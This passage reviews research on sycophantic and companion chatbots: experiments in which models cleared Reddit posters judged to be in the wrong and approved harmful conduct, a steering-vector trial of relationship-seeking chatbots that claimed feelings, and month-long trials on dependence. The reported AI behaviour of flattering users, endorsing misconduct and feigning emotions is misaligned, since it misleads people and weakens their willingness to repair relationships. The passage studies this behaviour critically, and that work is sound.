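The second set came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. In 51% of cases, the models replied that the poster was not in the wrong. The third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. Of the models' clear replies, 47% approved of the conduct.

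The models often expressed approval in neutral-sounding language. In an example from Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

The paper reports that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure is a difference in percentage points, averaged over the advice requests and the Reddit posts. It cannot be a ratio, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero. On ordinary advice, the models affirmed users' actions more than twice as often as people did, which is a larger relative difference than 49%.

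These rates leave out most of the models' replies. A typical model took a clear position on only 885 of 3,027 requests for advice. Its other replies were neutral or went along with the user implicitly, for instance by explaining how to do something without discussing whether to. According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the tests ran from March to August 2025, so they do not cover models from 2026.

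### Whether strangers' verdicts are a fair standard

The 51% figure is hard to interpret alone, because a coin toss would also clear about half of the authors who had lost the vote. An impartial model with erratic judgement could therefore score about the same as one that flatters users. Some of the verdicts may well be erratic. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* mentions research in which changing a post's pronouns or tone could reverse a model's verdict. Posts whose authors won the vote would help to tell the two kinds of model apart, because an erratic model would condemn many more of those authors than a flattering one would.

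*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a test that doesn't rely on votes. The test takes pairs of posts in which each side narrates the same conflict, and counts how often a model clears both narrators of blame. A high count suggests that the model sides with whoever is speaking, but sometimes nobody is to blame, and the Reddit forum has a separate verdict for such cases.

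Strangers also have biases. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) analysed 126,716 verdicts by 18,111 of the forum's commenters and linked the verdicts to intergroup bias, the tendency to judge people differently depending on whether they belong to one's own group.

In a letter to *Science* quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised the broader objection that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people respond in real social life, where humans flatter each other too. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that any single human baseline is imperfect. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often see AI as a neutral outsider, and they got similar results with paid online raters. They consider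 it an open question whether close friends would differ from chatbots more or less than strangers do.

For companion use, friends are probably the more important comparison. A chatbot that tells someone "you did nothing wrong" changes little if their best friend would have said the same, but they lose a useful correction if the friend would have said "you should ring her". The choice of baseline doesn't affect the experiments that follow, because they compare people who talked to different chatbots.

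### A quarrel at Christmas

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts. Readers had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had responded that they were not.

In one post, a man whose wife is six weeks pregnant quietly tells his parents the news at Christmas, in his brother's house. His brother's wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. When his siblings guess the news, he confirms it and asks them to keep it to themselves, but the brother tells his wife, who spends the rest of Christmas in tears. The man asks whether he was in the wrong.

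Some participants then read in a reply that he was not in the wrong, because it is natural to share happy news and he had tried to be considerate. Others read that he was in the wrong, because he could have waited and told his parents in private. Everyone wrote a message to the other person in the story. They then rated how far they had been in the right and how much they agreed with three statements: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves to prevent it happening again.

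The first experiment (804 people) also varied the style of the reply, which was either warm and chatty or neutral and machine-like. In the second (801 people), researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the text was the same.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers looked for fairly mild conflicts in which each side had a point, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party or visiting an ex's art show without telling one's partner. They instructed one version of the chatbot to regard the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to regard them as unreasonable and unacceptable. They told both versions to be polite and empathic, and not to suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about one.

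The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the agreeable AI than with the critical one. Most answers were on a scale from 1 to 7, and trust was on a scale from 0 to 7.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
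| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these differences were statistically significant. In the live chat, the effect sizes (d), estimated from the confidence intervals, were about 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.26 for willingness to repair. The live chat is the better guide to companion use, and its effects on both measures were at most half as large as those in the first experiment. People who know the other person and remember the quarrel can draw on more than the chatbot's opinion. After eight rounds with the critical chatbot, which treated their conduct as unacceptable, participants still rated themselves at about the midpoint of the scale.

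#### Warmth, source and apparent objectivity

A warm style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This fits the experiments on political opinions and conspiracy theories, where the content of a reply also mattered more than its style. Making a chatbot sound colder without changing its verdicts would therefore probably not solve the problem.

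The supposed source made no significant difference to these two outcomes either, although people trusted the reply more when they believed a person had written it. They rated the supposed human's integrity 1.09 points higher and were more inclined to go back for advice. So a flattering friend may influence someone's view of a quarrel as much as a flattering chatbot does. The chatbot differs mainly in how often it agrees and in being available at any hour.

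Agreement had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. This could mean that flattery is more persuasive when the adviser seems neutral. But the researchers measured perceived objectivity and did not assign it, so participants may have called the reply objective because they already found it convincing.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person less often than the other chatbot did, and much more rarely invited the user to consider that person's point of view. They suggest that this keeps users focused on themselves and so makes them less willing to repair the relationship. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the two chatbots also gave opposite verdicts on whether the user was in the wrong. An experiment could separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of mentioning the other person by having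 a chatbot say "you did nothing wrong, but she probably felt left out".

### Agreement compared with criticism

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, so they cannot show how much of each difference came from agreement and how much from criticism. In the live chat, people who talked to the agreeable chatbot gave themselves an average rating of about 5.1 for being in the right. If the average after a neutral conversation would have been 4.9, nearly all of the effect came from the critical chatbot lowering people's ratings. If it would have been 4.3, most of the effect came from the agreeable chatbot raising them.

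Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as mild approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to design. They also had standard versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 write the next reply at each point in the live chats, given the conversation so far, including the experimental chatbot's earlier replies. Both models endorsed users at rates much closer to the agreeable chatbot's than to the critical one's. The experiment therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the effect of replacing a typical 2025 chatbot with a consistently critical one. It provides less evidence about whether people were better off before consulting a chatbot.

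The critical chatbot also gave poor advice, because it had instructions to find fault with every user, including those who had behaved well. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the participants' real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. A person who apologises to keep the peace whenever a partner sulks might benefit from hearing that they did nothing wrong. The live chat experiment shows that a chatbot's verdict can change how people see their own quarrels, whether or not the verdict is fair.

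### Whether fewer people would actually apologise

In the imagined conflicts, 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault in the message they wrote, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. These messages were the researchers' closest measure of behaviour, and there was no follow-up to see whether participants made up with the other person.

This is a large difference, and writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box. But the recipients were fictional, so people gave up nothing and risked nothing by apologizing. The instructions also asked people to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong. Someone who has just read that they were right will naturally explain why, even if they would apologize to a real sister-in-law who was crying.

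In the experiments that Webb and Sheeran combined, effects on behaviour were a little over half as large as effects on intentions. As a rough estimate, if the same proportion held here, the live chat's effect of 0.26 on willingness to repair would mean an effect of about 0.14 on actual repair. With an effect that size, if 50 in 100 people made amends after talking to the critical chatbot, about 44 would do so after talking to the agreeable one.

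The true number could be higher or lower. Whether people apologise also depends on whether they get a chance to meet and what the other person does, and a warm text from a sister may outweigh anything a chatbot said. But a user can return to the chatbot each time they waver. The participants were also describing past conflicts, some of which they may have settled long before. Researchers could test this by recruiting people in the middle of a quarrel and asking both sides two weeks later whether anyone had apologised.

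### The support people want and the support they get

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agreeable chatbot changes what people expect from friends and family. They compared it with a neutral chatbot meant to present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Language models tend to agree even when not told to, so a second program removed validating phrases from the neutral chatbot's replies.

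In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation on which they wanted advice. Some rated how important various kinds of support would be in a conversation with someone close to them, and others rated the same for a conversation with an AI. People cared much more about getting emotional support (d = 0.77) and esteem support, which means recognition of one's strengths (d = 0.64), from humans than from AI. They cared somewhat more about gaining certainty from humans (d = 0.29), and the difference for information was close to zero.

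In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with one of the two chatbots. Those who used the agreeable one reported more emotional support (d = 0.54), esteem support (d = 0.73) and certainty (d = 0.39) than those who used the neutral one, but did not find it significantly more informative. The agreeable chatbot was therefore better at providing what people mainly seek from friends. No participants talked to a friend, so the study does not show how close the agreeable chatbot came to a good conversation with a person.

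In the third study, 592 people named the person they would normally ask about their situation before chatting with a chatbot. Afterwards, those who had used the agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26).

Both effects are small. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the user of the agreeable chatbot would expect more effort about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The evidence on effort is fairly weak (p = 0.03) and would narrowly miss significance under a strict correction for testing two main outcomes. The evidence on having talked enough is stronger (p = 0.002). Both effects were somewhat larger when the person named was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

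The raised-standard hypothesis predicts the expectation of more effort, since the friend had done nothing different and only the comparison had changed. Feeling that one has talked enough fits the idea that chatbots satisfy the need for contact. It could equally be a benefit, since someone who has settled a small worry about a colleague may have no reason to spend an evening on it with a friend.

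These were predictions about a conversation that had not taken place. People might expect talking to a friend to be hard and then find it easy. In that case, the effect would matter only if it stopped them from calling. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial tested whether repeated use changes people's actual social lives.

### Why one study found no extra blame

In an additional preregistered study with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether agreeable chatbots give people a worse opinion of those they quarrel with. They found that discussing a conflict once with an agreeable chatbot did not increase blame of the other person or reduce perspective-taking, compared with discussing it with a neutral chatbot.

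This finding is compatible with that of Cheng and colleagues, who asked people about their own conduct, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the other person. In mild conflicts, people can feel more in the right without thinking the other person is more in the wrong. For example, someone who went to an ex's art show can become surer that going was harmless and still see why their partner was upset.

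The comparison chatbots also differed. If criticism produced most of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found, there would be little difference between the effects of agreeing and neutral chatbots. But agreement and criticism might each produce about half of such a gap, as validation and questioning did in the gun control experiment, where they moved attitudes by similar amounts in opposite directions.

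A similar split in Cheng and colleagues' live chat would leave effects of about 0.3 on feeling in the right and 0.13 on willingness to repair. If Ibrahim and colleagues divided their 1,099 participants evenly between two chatbots, they could reliably detect an effect of about 0.17. They would probably have noticed an effect of 0.3 if they had asked about feeling in the right, but could easily have missed one of 0.13. Their main paper mentions the additional study only in a footnote that gives no effect sizes, so a small increase in blame remains possible.

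The null result on perspective-taking is the more surprising of the two, because the neutral chatbot was supposed to present several points of view. It also casts some doubt on Cheng and colleagues' explanation for the drop in willingness to repair. A user may keep the other person's feelings in mind even if the chatbot never mentions them.

Researchers could resolve much of this by comparing agreeable, neutral and critical chatbots and asking every participant how they judge their own conduct and the other person's, and how willing they are to make amends. For now, there is reasonably good evidence that a chatbot's verdict affects how people judge themselves, but only weak evidence that its agreement turns them against others.

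### What these results imply for tolerance of disagreement

None of these studies used a scale of tolerance for disagreement or watched people disagree. Willingness to repair is related to tolerance, but someone can be more willing to repair and less tolerant. A person who apologises at once because they cannot bear a quarrel would score higher on repair than one who refuses to apologise to a brother but still enjoys Sunday lunch with him, even though the first is less tolerant of disagreement.

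Expecting more effort to be understood is also different from being less tolerant of disagreement, since a friend can understand someone perfectly and still disagree. It could affect tolerance indirectly if people took their problems to friends less often and so heard fewer objections. Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who wrote a commentary on Cheng and colleagues' paper, told Scientific American that such friction feels bad but that people learn from it. One conversation is too short to test whether this indirect effect occurs.

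The ratings of the chatbots come closest to measuring tolerance for disagreement, because half of the participants had just heard an adviser disagree with them. They trusted the critical chatbot less and were less keen to return to it, which could lead people to choose agreeable advisers over time. But in the live chat they still rated the quality of its replies about 5 out of 7 on average. Most people could evidently hear that they had behaved badly and still see value in the advice, at least when it came politely from a machine they had no history with.

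A more direct test would put people in a real discussion after the chat. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people prepare with a chatbot that reinforces, opposes or balances their opinion, then discuss the subject online with other people. Researchers could adapt this design to private quarrels by pairing each participant with someone who takes the other side.

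## Month-long trials of attachment and dependence

Several research teams have asked people to talk to a chatbot daily for up to four weeks, mainly measuring attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and social life. These outcomes bear indirectly on reality-testing, belief revision and tolerance for disagreement. An attached user will probably keep coming back and so hear more of what the chatbot tends to say. Social life is relevant because the displacement hypothesis depends on users spending less time with other people.

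### Setting the dose of relationship-seeking

Kirk and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran the largest of these trials. They used a steering vector to vary in small steps how strongly a chatbot sought a bond with the user. Written instructions such as "be warm" give cruder control, and a participant can undo them by asking the chatbot to change its tone.

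A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through many layers of calculation before the model produces its next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer. Kirk and colleagues made and used theirs in three steps:

1. They had language models write thousands of example conversations, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it.
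2. A training program adjusted the vector, v, until adding it to the activations of Llama-3.1-70B, a freely downloadable model from Meta, made the relationship-seeking replies more likely. Subtracting it made the other replies more likely.
3. During the trial, they multiplied the vector by a dose, λ, and added the result to the activations, a, at layer 31, so that the model continued its calculation from a + λv.

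At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = +1 it jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and takes a personal interest in the user, while at λ = −1 it is cold and formal. When simulated users asked the models to change their manner, the steered model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models given only written instructions.

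The relationship-seeking vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose steadily from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to +1, but the more relationship-seeking versions were probably still more sycophantic. Some of the effects attributed to relationship-seeking may therefore come from the model agreeing more with users.

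The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who were asked to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to one of five doses, to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier sessions. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again a month later. People were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within either.

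### Liking the chatbot less and wanting it more

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure something gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but someone may keep opening a social media app every few minutes long after it has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues tested whether relationship-seeking chatbots also separate wanting from liking, mainly by comparing the two positive doses with the two negative ones.

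Liking for the relationship-seeking chatbots fell much as the researchers expected. After the first session, people rated these chatbots 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the reserved ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots had fallen by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the reserved ones had risen by 0.19. If both trends had continued, the gap would have closed after about 11 more sessions. People found the two kinds of chatbot about equally helpful throughout.

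The researchers measured wanting by asking people each Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. This separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It also rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, mostly because of a jump in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

Separation distress rose slightly faster with relationship-seeking chatbots than with the others. The published coefficient implies that the gap widened by about 3 points over the month, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.045). The evidence that liking faded is therefore stronger than the evidence that relationship-seeking increased wanting. People also felt less understood over the month, and this decline was somewhat steeper with the relationship-seeking chatbots.

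People's plans are better evidence of wanting. After a month, those who had talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in the future. A single session had no detectable effect on these plans a month later.

The researchers also offered participants a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took time and earned no extra pay. After a month of conversations, 44% accepted. The odds of accepting were about twice as high as in the single-session trial, which implies that roughly 28% accepted there. But on average, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to a relationship-seeking chatbot than to a reserved one.

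Kirk and colleagues also classified each person by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot rose or fell. Both rose in 45% of people, both fell in 18%, and only liking rose in 14%. The remaining 23% wanted the chatbot more but liked it less, which the researchers regard as a sign that dependence may be forming. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a reserved one. For people who also discussed personal matters instead of policy, they estimate one for every 11.

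The classification uses only the direction of change, so it includes a person whose sadness rose by one point and whose enjoyment fell by one. Average sadness rose in every group, so a small drop in enjoyment could be enough to put someone in this category. These figures therefore do not show that 23% of participants became dependent.

#### Why more was not always better

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at the higher dose, λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that reminisces about its childhood may put people off in a similar way.

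A typical model released in 2025 corresponds to an estimated dose of about 0.28. If that estimate is right, a developer who made such a model somewhat more relationship-seeking would get better ratings and more attached users. Single-conversation tests would exaggerate the benefit because they measure the appeal before it fades.

### No gain in well-being

Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on psychological health after a month. For a combined measure of well-being, depression and anxiety, the difference between the two kinds of chatbot was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For loneliness and social ties, the difference was 0.04, which was also not significant. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects. Everyone in this comparison used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether four weeks with any chatbot is better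 than four weeks without one.

People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (0.06 standard deviations). In a rough comparison with people in the single-session trial, the policy group had better emotional health after a month, while the group that discussed personal matters was about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that personal conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent on something more beneficial. It is unclear why discussing policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health, and differences between the people who joined each trial may partly explain the result.

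Conversations with relationship-seeking chatbots raised people's mood by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month. People who judge a companion chatbot by how they feel right after a conversation could easily overestimate how much it helps them.

### Believing that AI is conscious

After four weeks, people who had used relationship-seeking chatbots rated AI assistants as seeming more conscious, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. They also rated statements that AI actually is conscious, has feelings and is aware of itself 4.9 points higher, though most people still thought AI was not conscious. The 4.9-point difference did not appear after a single session, so it seems to need repeated contact.

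This result is the most relevant to reality-testing and belief revision. The questions were about AI assistants in general, so the facts were the same for every participant. Because participants were randomly assigned to a friendly or a cold chatbot, the difference in their answers shows that the chatbot's manner changed what they believed about the world. One possible explanation is that they believed the chatbot's claims to have feelings.

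The result is consistent with *Speaking to no one*, which suggests that a chatbot's displays of feeling encourage such beliefs. But Kirk and colleagues' friendlier chatbots were also more sycophantic, so their agreement with users may explain part of the effect.

A shift of 5 points in average belief that AI is conscious is very far from a delusion, although this belief is a common theme in chatbot-related delusions. The participants had not become certain, and the researchers had no sign that anyone would reject evidence against the idea. A person can also think a chatbot might have feelings and still judge correctly whether a colleague is angry with them.

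People's belief that AI is actually conscious kept rising with the dose, even though they liked the strongest dose less than the moderate one. How much people like a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects this belief.

### People who used ChatGPT more fared worse

In a trial run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked, and to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one. None of these assignments had a significant effect on the main outcomes, which were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

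People who chose to spend longer with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. The associations were small, with coefficients no larger than 0.06.

This second finding does not show that longer use caused the problems, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might become lonelier and also spend more time with ChatGPT. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not account for this, because the break-up came later. To test the effect of time, researchers would have to assign some people five minutes a day and others thirty, then compare the two groups as assigned.

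The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less, but either change could have happened without ChatGPT. People may join a study when they feel lonely and then recover, and they may go out less because the weather turns cold. If loneliness would have fallen twice as far without ChatGPT, ChatGPT did harm even though the average participant improved. The null result for the assigned conditions means only that the different ways of using ChatGPT had similar effects on these outcomes, whether beneficial, harmful or neutral.

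### Whom people would confide in

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a further outcome from the same trial, so it is not an independent confirmation. The 981 participants, the 28 days and the conditions are identical, and the paper refers readers to Fang and colleagues for the other results.

Before and after the trial, participants were asked whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and separately whether they would choose a human. The share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%, and the share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. The change depended heavily on what participants had talked about.

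| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The study had no group that went without a chatbot, but the impersonal group partly makes up for that here. Its members also used ChatGPT every day and filled in the same surveys, and their preferences barely changed. Because topics were assigned at random, the difference between the personal and impersonal groups is reasonable evidence that confiding in a chatbot makes people more willing to do so again and less inclined to choose a human.

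One reason for caution is that the groups differed before the trial began, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the impersonal group would have chosen an AI. Random assignment should produce a smaller gap between groups of about 330 people. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were included in the analysis, and people who disliked confiding in a machine may have been more likely to drop out of the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, but those who stayed may also have been more open to changing their minds about AI.

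The result also concerns what people said they would choose, and a person who now sees ChatGPT as another option may still ring the same friend just as often. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned topic on how much people socialised, so any change in behaviour was probably small, at least within the month.

Participants who received more messages that validated their feelings were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. This does not show that validation caused the shift, because researchers did not assign the amount of validation, and people who disclosed more gave the chatbot more feelings to validate.

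#### Expecting to be judged

Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments with single conversations, which help explain why people might confide in a chatbot. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their preference. After five minutes, 70.1% of those who talked to an AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person.

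Before the conversation, people expected a human to be much more judgemental than an AI. Those who then talked to a human found that person far less judgemental than they had expected (d = 1.02). This fits Dohnány and colleagues' concern that chatbots deprive socially anxious people of chances to test their fears.

The experiment favoured the human listeners in one respect, because they had instructions to be supportive, whereas a real brother might well be judgemental. Participants who had asked for a human got less emotional support from the stranger than they had expected, so the human conversation was not better in every way.

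### Trials that included people without a chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. The 155 who finished did their task on more than six days a week on average, and the researchers checked this with screenshots.

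The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale covering friendships, family ties and belonging), or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. With groups of 78 and 77 people, the study could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.45 or more. The result is good evidence against a large effect over three weeks, but the study could easily have missed a small harm or benefit.

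The one difference was that on days 7 and 14, Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to, at about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5 among the players. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. The earlier result counts against the idea that a chatbot satisfies the need for contact, which would predict a weaker wish. Replika may have made people want more company, or reminded them of what they lacked.

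#### The role of anthropomorphism

Guingrich and Graziano also looked for a process that the averages might hide. People who began the study with a stronger wish for company anthropomorphised Replika more, meaning that they attributed more human qualities to it, such as feelings or awareness. Those who anthropomorphised it more also reported that it had a greater effect on their relationships and dealings with other people.

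The researchers combined these links in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an association runs through a third factor. They estimated the link from wishing for company to anthropomorphism at 0.54, and the link from anthropomorphism to social impact at 0.30. The product of the two is an indirect effect of 0.16, more than half of the total association of 0.29. Among the people who played word games, the indirect effect was not significant.

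They suggest that this finding may be concerning, since many people are lonely. But the participants who saw Replika as most humanlike mostly said that it had helped their relationships. Anthropomorphism was unrelated to scores on the social health scale, so the benefit these participants reported may have been mainly an impression. Someone who feels that Replika is a friend may naturally say that it has been good for their social life.

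Participants were not randomly assigned to anthropomorphise the chatbot, so the analysis cannot establish that seeing it as human caused anything. The steering-vector trial shows how researchers could test this, because changing the dose changed how conscious AI seemed to people. They could use such a vector in a companion app and measure how users interact with their friends.

#### Habits after the trial

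In a follow-up survey four weeks after the study ended, 62% of the word-game players who replied had kept playing for at least a few days, while 22% of the Replika users who replied had kept chatting. Only six of those 65 Replika users were still using it. This is somewhat reassuring, since three weeks of a companion app does not seem to hook the average person. It is weaker evidence about people who download one because they want it. Word games are also a demanding comparison, because publishers offer a new puzzle each day to bring players back.

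#### Loneliness with and without AI

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-term university students. Each day, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a supportive AI "friend" and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, though it also did no clear harm.

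*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared 306 people who were asked to give up AI for two weeks with 319 others. Loneliness fell more among those who gave it up (p = 0.028), and they socialised more. This suggests that ordinary AI use may displace some human contact. But the participants had used AI for many purposes, including work, so the finding is not specifically about companion use. Those who gave up AI also knew they were giving something up, and some may have made a special effort to see friends.

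Longer trials of chatbots designed for psychological support have had better results. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, compared such a chatbot with group therapy and a waiting list among 977 students over 12 weeks. The chatbot reduced anxiety and improved well-being more than either alternative, and the advantage was still there three months later. This shows that weeks of emotional conversation with an AI can be good for people, but it does not contradict the null results for companion chatbots, because a program designed to treat anxiety may work quite differently from one designed for company.

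### Memory and personalisation

The trials so far give little support to the idea that a chatbot seems more like a friend and becomes harder to give up if it remembers a user's troubles. In Kirk and colleagues' study, memory did not affect people's psychological health or how much they liked the chatbot. It made people see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend and AI as somewhat more conscious, but relationship-seeking had a much larger effect on both. Relationship-seeking made even chatbots with no memory seem more personalised, by 13 points out of 100.

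In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied personalisation. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships. One version had no information about them, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long questionnaire about their personality, habits and life.

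People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent with each session, but neither kind of personalisation sped this up. This counts somewhat against Morrin and colleagues' suggestion that memory makes a chatbot seem more reliable. However, five days may be too short for memory to matter, because a chatbot can refer to earlier conversations after a week but needs months to build up a shared history.

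Akbulut and colleagues also asked people how comfortable they were seeking advice from a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend and an expert. They report that comfort with the human advisers fell among people who used the chatbot with memory or the one without personalisation. Comfort with friends and experts did not fall in the same way among people whose chatbot used a profile from a questionnaire. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a profile seems more like a machine, and so is less of a substitute for a person.

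This explanation is speculative. The difference from the unpersonalised version was significant for experts but not for friends. The researchers' coefficients for the fall compare comfort with human advisers to comfort with the chatbot at the end of the study, adjusted for comfort at the start. They show that people ended up more comfortable with the chatbot, but not how far their comfort with other people fell. The study had no group without AI, so five days of thinking about difficult relationships could also have made people warier of asking anyone.

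### Which of the three capacities the trials measured

None of these researchers used a scale of reality-testing or delusional thinking. The nearest measure was Kirk and colleagues' set of questions about one belief, whether the chatbot and other AI are conscious. They did not check whether users had become worse at interpreting events in their own lives.

Kirk and colleagues collected data on belief revision but have yet to report the results, which they have reserved for a separate paper. People in the policy group rated their support for a proposal before and after each conversation, in which the chatbot always argued in favour. Every week, participants also discussed a moral dilemma with the chatbot, and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The results of these persuasion tasks could show whether people become easier to influence as they grow attached, and whether a relationship-seeking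 chatbot is more persuasive.

Akbulut and colleagues included a small test of uncritical acceptance. After the fifth session, a chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants decided which to accept. Those with a personalised chatbot accepted no more impossible suggestions than the others. But the researchers gave the test only once and had no group without AI, so the test cannot show whether five days of advice had made people more or less critical.

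None of these trials measured tolerance for disagreement. It is related only indirectly to whom people would confide in and how comfortable they are asking a friend for advice, which affect how often they hear objections.

The total amount of conversation was also small. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial talked to the chatbot for about two to three and a half hours over the month, and those in Fang and colleagues' trial for about two and a half. The heavy users in Manoli and colleagues' survey spent more than three hours a week with their chatbots. An effect that takes 50 hours of conversation to develop would not have appeared in any of these companion trials.

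Finally, none of the researchers in the month-long trials set out to vary how much the chatbot agreed with people. Sycophancy rose with the dose in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but they did not separate its effects from those of the chatbot's jokes, claims to have feelings and expressions of personal interest. Ibrahim and colleagues did vary agreement, in a three-week trial.

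## A three-week trial of agreeable, neutral and challenging AI

Ibrahim and colleagues ran their trial in early 2026 with 1,364 American adults, recruited to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. The trial comes closest to testing what prolonged agreement does to people, because the researchers randomly assigned how agreeable each participant's chatbot was and the conversations continued for three weeks.

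### Four groups and twelve conversations

Three of the four groups talked to a chatbot about personal matters roughly every other day, for 12 sessions. At each session, participants chose one of 16 topics, such as relationships, careers or everyday habits, and took 7 to 20 turns. The researchers asked the fourth group only to fill in surveys at the beginning and end, so some of its members may have kept using ChatGPT or another chatbot on their own.

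All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone and format. They differed in how they treated the user's views:

- The agreeable chatbot had instructions to agree with the user's views and support them.
- The neutral chatbot worked as in the researchers' single-conversation studies, presenting several perspectives without taking sides.
- The challenging chatbot had the neutral one's instructions plus a hidden opening exchange, in which a user asked it to point out contradictions and flawed reasoning.

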